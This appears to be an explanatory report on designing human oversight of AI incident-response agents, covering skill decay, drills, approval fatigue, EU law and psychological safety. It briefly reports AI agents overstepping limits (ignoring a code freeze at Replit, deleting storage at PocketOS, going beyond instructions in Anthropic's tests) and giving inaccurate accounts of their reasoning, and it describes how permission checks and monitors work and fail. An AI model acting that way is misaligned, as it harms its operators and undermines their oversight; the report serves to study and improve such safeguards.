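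Gan and Gan calculate how much skill a company would keep if it weighed the cost of practice and training against all the harm from missed errors. After the checker has worked for a long time, the results are:

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution to d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Skill the company keeps | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
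| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The strong checker is still the better one to have. Averaged over good and bad periods, a company with it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for a company with the weak one. But when their checkers are down, the company with the strong checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. In the model, its managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so they are not complacent.

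These figures come from a model with invented inputs, and nobody has observed them in a real company. Gan and Gan assume, for example, that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time and that people lose 15% of their skill each period. The result also depends on the assumption that the checker substitutes for skill. If experts benefit more from a good checker than beginners do, improving the checker could make expert skill more valuable. The model also leaves out situation awareness.

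The model assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. This is especially doubtful for outages, because the same fault can break a system and the tools for checking it. In the Apache incident discussed at the STELLA workshop, engineers lost some of their monitoring along with their servers. If errors are more common when the checker is down, a company that followed the model would keep too little skill.

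A company could instead set a minimum standard, such as detecting half of all errors whenever the checker is down. In the model, this raises costs by about 15% for the company with the strong checker and does not change them for the other two. Reviewers could also be more suspicious during a failure. If they may wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the company with the strong checker immediately detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

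Managers might also plan to retrain people once the checker has failed, but the training may come too late. Suppose a company needs a skill of 1 to meet its standard, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first counts four periods later. Skill then changes as follows:

| Periods since the checker failed | Company that starts with 1 | Company that starts with 1.372 |
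|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Skill shrinks by 10% three times before the training takes effect, so the company must start with a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. It could start with less if some training was already under way, or if working without the checker kept people in practice.

This calculation matters most for long interruptions, such as a company losing access to its AI supplier for months. Most outages last hours, which is too short for Ruth's skill to fade much or for her to retrain, so she has to manage with the skill she had when she was paged.

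### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators require people to stay in practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules that require licensed reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse certain abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

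Rules on recent experience protect only the skills that people practise. In the three months before the Air France crash, each of the three pilots had made at least five take-offs and six landings. One had flown the outward leg to Rio to get the recent experience his rating required. But take-offs and landings give a pilot no practice at flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

Google's advice that engineers should be on call at least once or twice a quarter could fail in the same way. Being on call kept engineers in practice when it meant diagnosing problems, but an engineer can now spend a week on call just approving an agent's restarts.

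Encouraging people to practise may not be enough. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no good way of knowing how often pilots did so.

### Drills in software, and whether drills work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of every shift, or else training them on simulators. An engineer could similarly investigate an occasional incident before reading the agent's brief. This gives practice with common faults, but engineers still need drills for rare ones.

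In a game day, a team deliberately causes or simulates a failure and responds as if it were real. The team may use fault injection, which means introducing a fault such as a slow database. Google runs a company-wide disaster exercise every year. Its on-call guide also recommends a role-playing game called Wheel of Misfortune, in which an engineer talks through how to handle a made-up or past outage. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random. Programs like this mainly test whether the software can handle a failure, and if it does so without help, the engineers get no practice.

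The evidence that practice preserves skill comes mostly from other professions. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a precise landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. Pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that practice maintained their skill. But it suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

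McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined medical studies and found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Those studies show that drills can build a skill, but not that occasional drills will preserve it for years. None of this research tested on-call engineers.

Drills can also fail to help. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airline, but they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults.

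All three Air France pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season. In the exercise, the airspeed readings disagreed but no stream of messages appeared, and the pilots knew what was coming. The BEA thought this might explain why the copilots did not connect the real failure with the procedure they had practised.

A useful drill should surprise the participants. Bainbridge pointed out that a trainer can choose a fault the trainee has never seen, but nobody can simulate a fault no one has thought of. Training therefore has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. At the London shop, a colleague could break a test copy of checkout, falsify a graph and switch off the agent. Ruth would have to practise doubting her instruments and testing her first explanation, which would be useful in almost any outage.

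Checking whether drills preserve skill takes more work than running them. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among sound cases and testing people without the checker, counting both false alarms and misses. Even with 100 cases of each kind, the standard error of a skill score would be about 0.8. In their model, people at the company with the medium checker would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice or training, so one such test could easily miss the decline. A few game days a year cannot measure a decline that small, although they can still reveal that nobody on the team remembers how to restore the database from a backup.

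## Designing the oversight role

A company can keep its engineers well practised and still give them an impossible oversight job. Suppose that after the checkout outage, the London shop decides to let its AI agent make changes in production. The shop must then settle what the agent may do alone, what Ruth must approve, and how to make her approval a useful check.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce an AI system's risks only by meeting four conditions:

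| Condition | Meaning | How Ruth could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Her stop button only sends the agent a message |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | The agent's brief gives a conclusion without the evidence |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it out | She was asleep three minutes ago |
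| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight | Her bonus depends on how many tickets the agent closes |

Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was one. Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge. Ruth can be unsure why checkout failed and still know enough to refuse a deletion.

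Self-control is probably the hardest condition to meet at night. Sterz and colleagues write that people can lose it through severe lack of sleep or through work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A better stop button won't make Ruth alert at 2:03 a.m., so the shop can only leave her fewer decisions to make then.

Meeting three of the conditions well does not make up for failing the fourth. Some measures help with one condition and harm another. If Ruth has to justify her decisions, she may check more carefully. But if she has to write a report only when she overrules the agent, she may approve a doubtful action to avoid the paperwork. The shop could ask for the same short explanation whether she approves the action or overrules the agent.

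Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given job needs. They argue for their account but did not test it on overseers. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives it some support. In that experiment, people overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash when they had no meaningful choice. These findings are about feelings, though, and a person who feels well informed may still miss an error.

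The conditions also affect how the oversight job should be designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, links self-control to a stimulating task and enough autonomy, and causal power to a role that feels meaningful. A job that consists of clicking "approve" offers little stimulation, autonomy or meaning.

### How much of each kind of work to automate

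In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model for deciding what to automate. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each of these to a different degree. The London shop's agent did nearly all of the information gathering and much of the analysis, but carried out none of the actions.

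For choosing and carrying out actions, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped devise in the 1970s:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and then always informs the person |
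| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If Ruth does not answer, the agent waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 6 therefore suits actions where a long delay would do more harm than a mistake, such as blocking an attack. It would be a bad way to delete order records, because the agent would delete them even if Ruth was asleep and could not object.

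Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended choosing a level of automation mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. Bainbridge criticised the reverse approach, in which people are left with whatever the designer could not automate.

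The model fits an AI agent less well. An agent may choose dozens of steps in one investigation, so a single level cannot describe its whole job. A low level also doesn't guarantee safety. For example, the agent's diagnosis at 2:03 a.m. encouraged Ruth to switch payment providers for no benefit.

### Dividing up the checkout outage

Here is one way to divide the work of that night between the agent and the engineers. "Approval" means the agent prepares the action and a person approves or rejects it. "Person" means someone works out what to do, perhaps with the agent's help.

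| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Blast radius | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and counting database connections | There is nothing to undo | Almost none | Seconds | Agent |
| Trying to buy socks with a test card | Yes, by cancelling the order | One order | Seconds | Agent |
| Paging a second engineer | No | One person's sleep | A few minutes | Agent |
| Switching to the backup payment provider | Yes, in about a quarter of an hour | Everyone trying to pay | A few minutes | Approval |
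| Turning recommendations off | Yes, quickly | Half the homepage | A few minutes | Approval, unless the shop has set its priorities in advance |
| Restoring the old setting, which restarts 20 servers | Yes, but not any outage it causes | Recommendations, and possibly checkout | Until morning, once checkout works | Approval |
| Refunding customers who paid but have no order | Only by charging them again | Those customers | Until working hours | Approval |
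| Stopping the warehouse job | No, it has to start again | The next day's parcels | A few minutes | Person |
| Telling customers what has happened | No | Everyone who reads the notice | A few minutes | Person |

Reversibility is the main criterion for deciding which actions need human approval, but not the only one. An engineer who is paged can't get the lost sleep back, but the harm is small and a delay could be expensive. Helen also had to choose between late parcels and lost sales, and a proposal with a single "approve" button would hide that choice from her.

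The time available for the same action can change. Restoring the old setting was a reasonable option at 2:47, when customers could not pay. At 3:10 checkout was working, so the restarts could wait for someone who had slept.

Requiring approval would not have prevented the mistake with the payment provider, because Ruth believed the provider had failed and would have approved the switch immediately. Her mistake did little damage because she could reverse it and the shop had a backup provider. For that row of the table, making the switch easy to reverse protects customers better than requiring approval from someone who shares the agent's wrong explanation.

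If Ruth needs more time to wake up and read the evidence than the outage allows, requiring her approval also just adds delay. If the shop has already decided that checkout takes priority over recommendations, it can let the agent turn recommendations off at level 6 or 7. Helen would keep the decision about the parcels because nobody had set a rule for it.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

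Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them used agents every day. They described four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | When | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Listing things it must never delete | Agents do not always follow instructions |
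| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Drafting a plan with it and splitting the task into small pieces | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glancing at its log of actions | Its account of its reasoning can be wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Reading the changed code and running tests | Developers understand code less well if they did not write it |

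The developers rarely watched agents in real time. Some noticed trouble only indirectly, for example when a task took unusually long. Those who did catch a mistake midway often had to stop the agent and start again. The researchers suggest that developers skipped monitoring partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

Most of the discussion was about checking finished work, where the developers took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and thinking that the lines "looked legit". Another asked two agents the same question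 and was more confident when they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. That seems fair, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Skimming is safer for a prototype that no customer will use, because a failure would do little harm. Relying on passed tests is riskier because they show only that the code does what the tests check. The London shop's configuration change would probably have passed its tests, since it did no harm until the warehouse job started.

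One interviewee proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code. A shop could do this for a tool that formats reports, because a person can list what a correct report contains. Doing the same for its checkout would be much riskier, because a failure can come from two individually harmless changes that nobody thought to test together.

The developers already checked more when more was at stake. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. A company could make this a rule, so that the amount of checking does not depend on who is on duty.

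The study is limited because it relied on developers' accounts of their own behaviour and did not measure how many mistakes got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers were also writing software rather than responding to outages, which leave little time to draft a careful plan with an agent. Control set up beforehand is probably the most useful of the four for on-call work, because Ruth can write the list of forbidden actions on a weekday afternoon. Software outside the model then has to enforce the list, as the Replit and PocketOS cases showed.

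### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means approving requests with less and less attention because there are so many of them. The best figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, those who met a planted dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 requests. This is better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, since most requests are probably safe. The second group may have differed in other ways, such as by working faster, so fatigue may not explain all of the difference. Even the testers who met the command early failed to refuse it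 about five times in six.

Many users had stopped answering permission requests. Nearly half of those who ran the tool from a command line had written their own rules to allow certain commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent had at some point bypassed permissions or told the tool to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less oversight than one that requires it for only a few, because its engineers will turn the requests off.

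Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often have rejected a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% isn't a measure of safety. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal when they have an opinion on its subject.

Arithmetic alone rules out careful review of everything. Suppose the London shop's agent takes 400 actions a day, and a proper check takes six minutes:

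400 × 6 minutes = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours

That is a full day's work for five engineers. One engineer with eight hours would have 72 seconds for each action. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible, the shop can afford to spend much longer on each of those:

20 × 15 minutes = 300 minutes, or 5 hours

Checking a random 5% of the other 380 afterwards, at six minutes each, adds just under two hours. One person could do all of this in a day, but the work would be dull, so the shop would do better to share it.

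This saving depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. At PocketOS, deleting storage was reversible through the hosting company's dashboard but not through the direct request that the agent sent, so a list that classed "delete storage" as reversible would have been disastrously wrong for the agent. Engineers need to test the undo step by the route the agent will use.

Anthropic sorts actions in a similar way. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, since reading changes nothing and developers can reverse the edits. A second model checks riskier actions, such as running commands. If that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and involve a person. An incident agent could follow the same rule, which would limit the runaway repairs that Hochstein fears.

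In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. In the missed cases, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up some code, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. The check never sees Claude's explanations, so that Claude cannot talk it into a bad decision. A human reviewer could get the same protection by looking at the exact command and what it will affect before reading the agent's case for it.

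Some engineers already focus their oversight on actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who leaves three or four agents working at once and checks in when necessary. But when an agent comments on a colleague's code, Kai reviews each comment before it goes out.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's answer first. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their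 own. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two sets of answers and criticise the doctor's.

Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's. The gap of about three points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Without AI, the second group averaged 75%, based on their answers before they saw the AI's. On final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first did about 9% better. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group.

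The trial by Everett and colleagues was not designed to measure whether committing first helps when the AI is wrong, which is when it is supposed to help. The AI was good at these cases, and the researchers did not plant wrong answers. When an AI is usually right, anchoring on its answer raises average performance, so this result is weaker evidence against making people commit first than it appears.

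The AI also anchored on the answers of doctors who went first, which it received along with the case. It tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. So some of those doctors got a less independent second opinion. If the London shop wants an independent opinion, Ruth should keep her theory to herself until the agent has finished its investigation.

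Even applied well, this rule would not have helped Ruth at 2:03 a.m., because her own first guess was also the payment company. Writing it down might have made her more attached to it. Committing to a guess first protects against errors the AI introduces, but not against errors the person and the AI both make. The rule would be more useful for Helen, who could look at the raw evidence before reading either Ruth's theory or the agent's.

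### Adding friction

Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes someone think before accepting an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these functions in an experiment on nutrition decisions with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did.

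However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. Participants in an experiment can't turn off an annoying screen, but Anthropic's figures show what can happen when users can. The shop should therefore add friction to only a few actions and make it hard to bypass.

The best friction makes the reviewer look at something relevant. Requiring Ruth to type how many order records the agent will delete makes her check the number, whereas she could spend a ten-second delay before the deletion looking at her phone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?", which is close to what Helen asked Ruth at 2:30, but they have not tested these questions on people who oversee agents.

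### Reviewing work in batches

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because a reviewer can judge related actions side by side. Reviewers might also see where a series of harmless-looking steps is leading, which Huang worried they would miss when approving the steps one at a time.

The evidence for reviewing changes in batches is indirect. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people scrutinise larger proposals more, and some developers complained to Dhanorkar and colleagues about having to review everything again after each small correction. But the same developers split tasks into small pieces because those were easier to check. A batch of 60 changes could encourage the skimming that batching is meant to prevent.

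Reviewers also need to see each batch before the agent's actions can do any damage. If the agent is working on a copy of the code, it can finish everything and then wait for review. In production, it can group its proposed actions but must not carry out an irreversible one until someone has reviewed it. During an outage, a batch should probably contain one fix, how to undo it, and what engineers should see on the monitoring graphs if it works.

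### Planting errors

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping known errors into the work they review. These tests must not cause harm. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

Small tests give very rough estimates. If Ruth catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of her detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If she caught 60 out of 100, the interval would still run from about 50% to 70%. At one planted error a week, it would take nearly two years to reach 100, and by then both Ruth and the agent would have changed.

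The shop could reach 100 sooner by combining results from the whole on-call team. The combined results would reveal less about any individual, which may be an advantage. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers may also start working to improve their scores. A reviewer who loses points for missed errors can refuse everything suspicious, so the shop needs to count wrong refusals as well.

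Planted errors could make reviewers more alert as well as test them, since people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. But an engineer who expects tests might mistake a real emergency for one. Planting errors during an outage would also be reckless, so the tests would only measure how engineers perform during routine work, and they will probably do worse in an outage at three in the morning.

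### Breaks, rotation and who should review

Some of the oldest evidence supports breaks. Mackworth found that half an hour's rest reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. Anthropic's figures also suggest limiting how many requests one person answers in a session, but neither source establishes the right limit for a company. Fifty requests was only where Anthropic divided its results, and 50 file edits are less tiring than 50 database changes.

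Rotation is harder during an outage than in routine work because somebody has to explain to the new engineer what the team has tried, and the new engineer may misunderstand. A fresh reviewer has more self-control but less knowledge of the incident. Changing shifts makes sense in an outage that has lasted six hours, but perhaps not in one that an alert team is about to fix. Engineers can also rotate between work with the agent and work without it, which helps keep them in practice.

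Separating the overseer from the beneficiary is meant to protect fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses AI to help choose job candidates and also has to watch for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to interview people whose applications look weaker. An on-call engineer woken at night has a simpler conflict, since approving the agent's fix may be the quickest way to get back to sleep.

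An independent reviewer has less incentive to approve an action but usually knows less about the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both expertise and independence, but a team of three may not be able to provide both. The shop could keep Ruth as the reviewer for ordinary fixes and bring in Helen for irreversible ones. It should also avoid rewarding either of them for the number of actions they approve.

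The sign-off rule is disputed, but Amazon's 90-day reset was still a large trial of shared review. The company has not published how many errors the extra reviewers caught. A second reviewer helps only if they feel free to object.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

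Article 14 is mainly about providers, the companies that develop such systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
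- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must monitor the system, and must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

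These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is not obvious whether giving an old incident agent a new language model would count as a significant change.

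Most incident agents will probably fall outside both articles. The London shop is outside the EU, and repairing the checkout of a similar shop in Paris would not make an agent high-risk. The critical infrastructure category covers safety components, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It excludes systems meant solely for automation or service efficiency. An agent that restarts an electricity company's billing servers would therefore probably not qualify, while one that detects dangerous overloads and cuts the power might.

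The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Override and stop controls provide causal power, and understanding the system provides epistemic access. The duty on automation bias is weaker, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Training had made the doctors in Pakistan aware of the bias, but they still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

Stopping "in a safe state" may be the most useful requirement for a company to copy, even if the law doesn't apply to it. If Ruth stops the agent when it has restarted 11 of the 20 recommendations servers, the other nine will still have the new setting and may go on holding connections that checkout needs. The agent's designers have to decide beforehand whether stopping means leaving the servers as they are, finishing the restarts or returning them to their state before the restarts.

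## Psychological safety in teams that run critical systems

A stop button only helps if somebody is willing to press it. Suppose Maya, who joined the London shop two months ago, is watching the agent restart servers and thinks it has chosen the wrong ones. Helen approved the plan, and nobody else in the channel has objected. If Maya stops the agent and is wrong, she will have made the outage longer in front of the people who decide whether to keep her on. She avoids that risk by staying quiet, since nobody will know she noticed a problem even if she was right.

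What Maya does depends partly on psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined it as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks. Members who share this belief expect that nobody will embarrass, reject or punish them for asking a question, disagreeing or admitting a mistake.

### Trust, comfort, standards and job security

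Trust is usually one person's expectation about another, whereas psychological safety describes a whole group. An engineer might trust one colleague completely and still not want to question another in front of a dozen people. But the two ideas overlap a lot, and Edmondson could not conclusively separate them with her data.

Psychological safety should make disagreement more common, so a safe team isn't necessarily a comfortable one. Close friends, by contrast, may avoid disagreeing to protect the friendship. Edmondson studied a team that stained furniture and thanked anyone who pointed out drips on a finished part. The team used to respond by looking for a fault to hold against the critic, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*.

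Psychological safety does not mean low standards. Edmondson writes in *The Fearless Organization* that it "is not immunity from consequences". In an interview, *Amy Edmondson on Psychological Safety & Intrinsic Motivation*, she describes a grid with psychological safety on one axis and performance standards on the other. People have good reason to hide problems when standards are high and safety is low. In a team with high safety but low standards, an engineer can comfortably report a broken graph, but nobody will fix it.

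Psychological safety is also different from job security. People may speak freely on a team even though the company could lay off half of them, and someone with a job for life may still dread asking a stupid question. Edmondson expected companies to offer less job security in future but thought teams could still give people some psychological safety. The distinction matters when a team works with AI, because Helen can thank Maya for raising a doubt but can't promise that the agent will never take Maya's job.

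### Why better hospital teams reported more mistakes

Managers can mistake a silent team for a reliable one. Edmondson came across this problem in a 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer drug errors. For six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager and their own performance more highly had more detected errors, with correlations of about 0.75.

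Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Some invented figures show how this could reverse a comparison:

| | Open unit | Fearful unit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a month | 20 | 40 |
| Share that staff reveal | 80% | 20% |
| Errors that managers know about | 16 | 8 |

The fearful unit makes twice as many errors, but a manager who saw only the last row would think it was twice as safe.

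Two findings support this explanation. Errors that came to light only because somebody reported them correlated strongly with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching (0.79). For errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was only 0.31, which could easily be chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

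The study cannot show that open units really made fewer errors, since nobody could count the undetected ones. It is still a good reason not to reward an on-call team for reporting few problems. Customers will complain if checkout stops working, but near misses and an agent's bad advice may leave little trace unless somebody mentions them. If reported problems rise after Helen encourages people to speak up, managers should check an independent measure, such as failed payments, before deciding that the service has become less reliable.

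### Evidence from other work teams

In a 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also reported how often their team did things that help it learn, such as seeking feedback and looking for ways to improve its work. Managers outside each team also rated its learning and performance.

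Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much learning the teams reported, and 35% of the variation in the managers' ratings of their learning. It correlated with the managers' ratings of performance at 0.47. Once Edmondson took learning into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance, which fits her theory that it helps teams mainly by letting them learn. But she measured everything at about the same time in one company, so the study cannot establish cause and effect, and success may also make people feel safe.

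Frazier and colleagues (2017) later combined the results of many studies. Their correlations, adjusted for unreliable measurement, include:

| Outcome | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|
| A team's learning behaviour | 0.52 |
| A team's information sharing | 0.50 |
| A team's task performance | 0.29 |
| An individual's performance, by subjective ratings | 0.40 |
| An individual's performance, by objective measures | 0.07 |

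The correlation of 0.29 for team performance would explain only about 8% of the differences between teams (0.29²). For individuals, the relationship nearly disappeared when researchers measured performance objectively, for example by course results. Frazier and colleagues did not find the same gap for teams. But only 13% of all the correlations came from studies that took their two measures from different sources, and people who like their team may rate everything about it favourably. Published studies of individual performance also found a much stronger relationship than unpublished ones (0.54 against 0.19).

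Questionnaires that measure psychological safety have had little testing. Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* describes a 2024 review of 217 studies covering about 504,000 people. Answers within each questionnaire were reasonably consistent, but the review found very little other evidence that the scores were valid. A small rise in a team's score after a training day might therefore not reflect a real improvement.

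Experiments on psychological safety are rare. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran one at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and randomly varied what the meetings were about. Psychological safety rose when the meetings focused on employees' psychological needs. This is much better evidence than a survey that managers can change psychological safety, but it doesn't show that the change would help a team during an outage.

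### Evidence from software teams

The best-known evidence from a technology company is correlational. In 2012 Google began Project Aristotle, a study of what made its own teams effective. According to Fisher College of Business, Google analysed 180 teams and concluded that how members treated one another mattered far more than who they were. Teams with high psychological safety were twice as likely to be rated "effective". Because Google compared existing teams, it could not rule out that good results had made people feel safe. It published its conclusions as advice to managers, not as a scientific paper with the data.

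DORA, a long-running research programme that is now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software. In 2019 it reported that psychological safety predicted better software delivery. The finding is relevant to on-call work because DORA measures delivery partly by how quickly a team restores service after a failure. However, the prediction comes from a statistical model of survey answers, and respondents estimated their own recovery times.

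Academic research on software teams is less developed. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026) describes the evidence as scattered across topics and kinds of team. *Psychological safety in software workplaces* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found psychological safety influences how people take part in daily team meetings. Those meetings put less pressure on people than an outage, when they have minutes to decide whether to speak and may not know everyone in the channel.

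### Speaking up during an outage

None of these studies involved observing people during an outage, so the effect of psychological safety on their response is inferred. The inference is plausible because responders often have to do something embarrassing before anyone knows whether it was necessary.

Waking a colleague, for example, immediately disturbs someone and may make the caller look helpless, while the benefit is uncertain. Ruth got her first page at 2:03 a.m. and asked for help at 2:30. Fixation explains much of that delay, but an engineer afraid of looking incompetent might have waited until 3:00. The shop could have its software page a second engineer whenever checkout has been down for 15 minutes, so that the first engineer doesn't have to decide whether to admit defeat.

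Admitting confusion also gives other people information. When Ruth says she does not understand why the backup provider is failing too, Helen learns that the payment explanation does not account for that failure. If Ruth had said only that she was still working on the switch, Helen would have had no reason to question that explanation.

Halting a rollout is awkward because the decision is easy to criticise afterwards, even when it succeeds. The shop can reduce this awkwardness by agreeing in advance that anyone may halt a rollout without permission, but only the commander may resume it. Maya would then be following a rule rather than overruling Helen. She may still hesitate if the last person who halted a rollout had to spend a week defending the decision.

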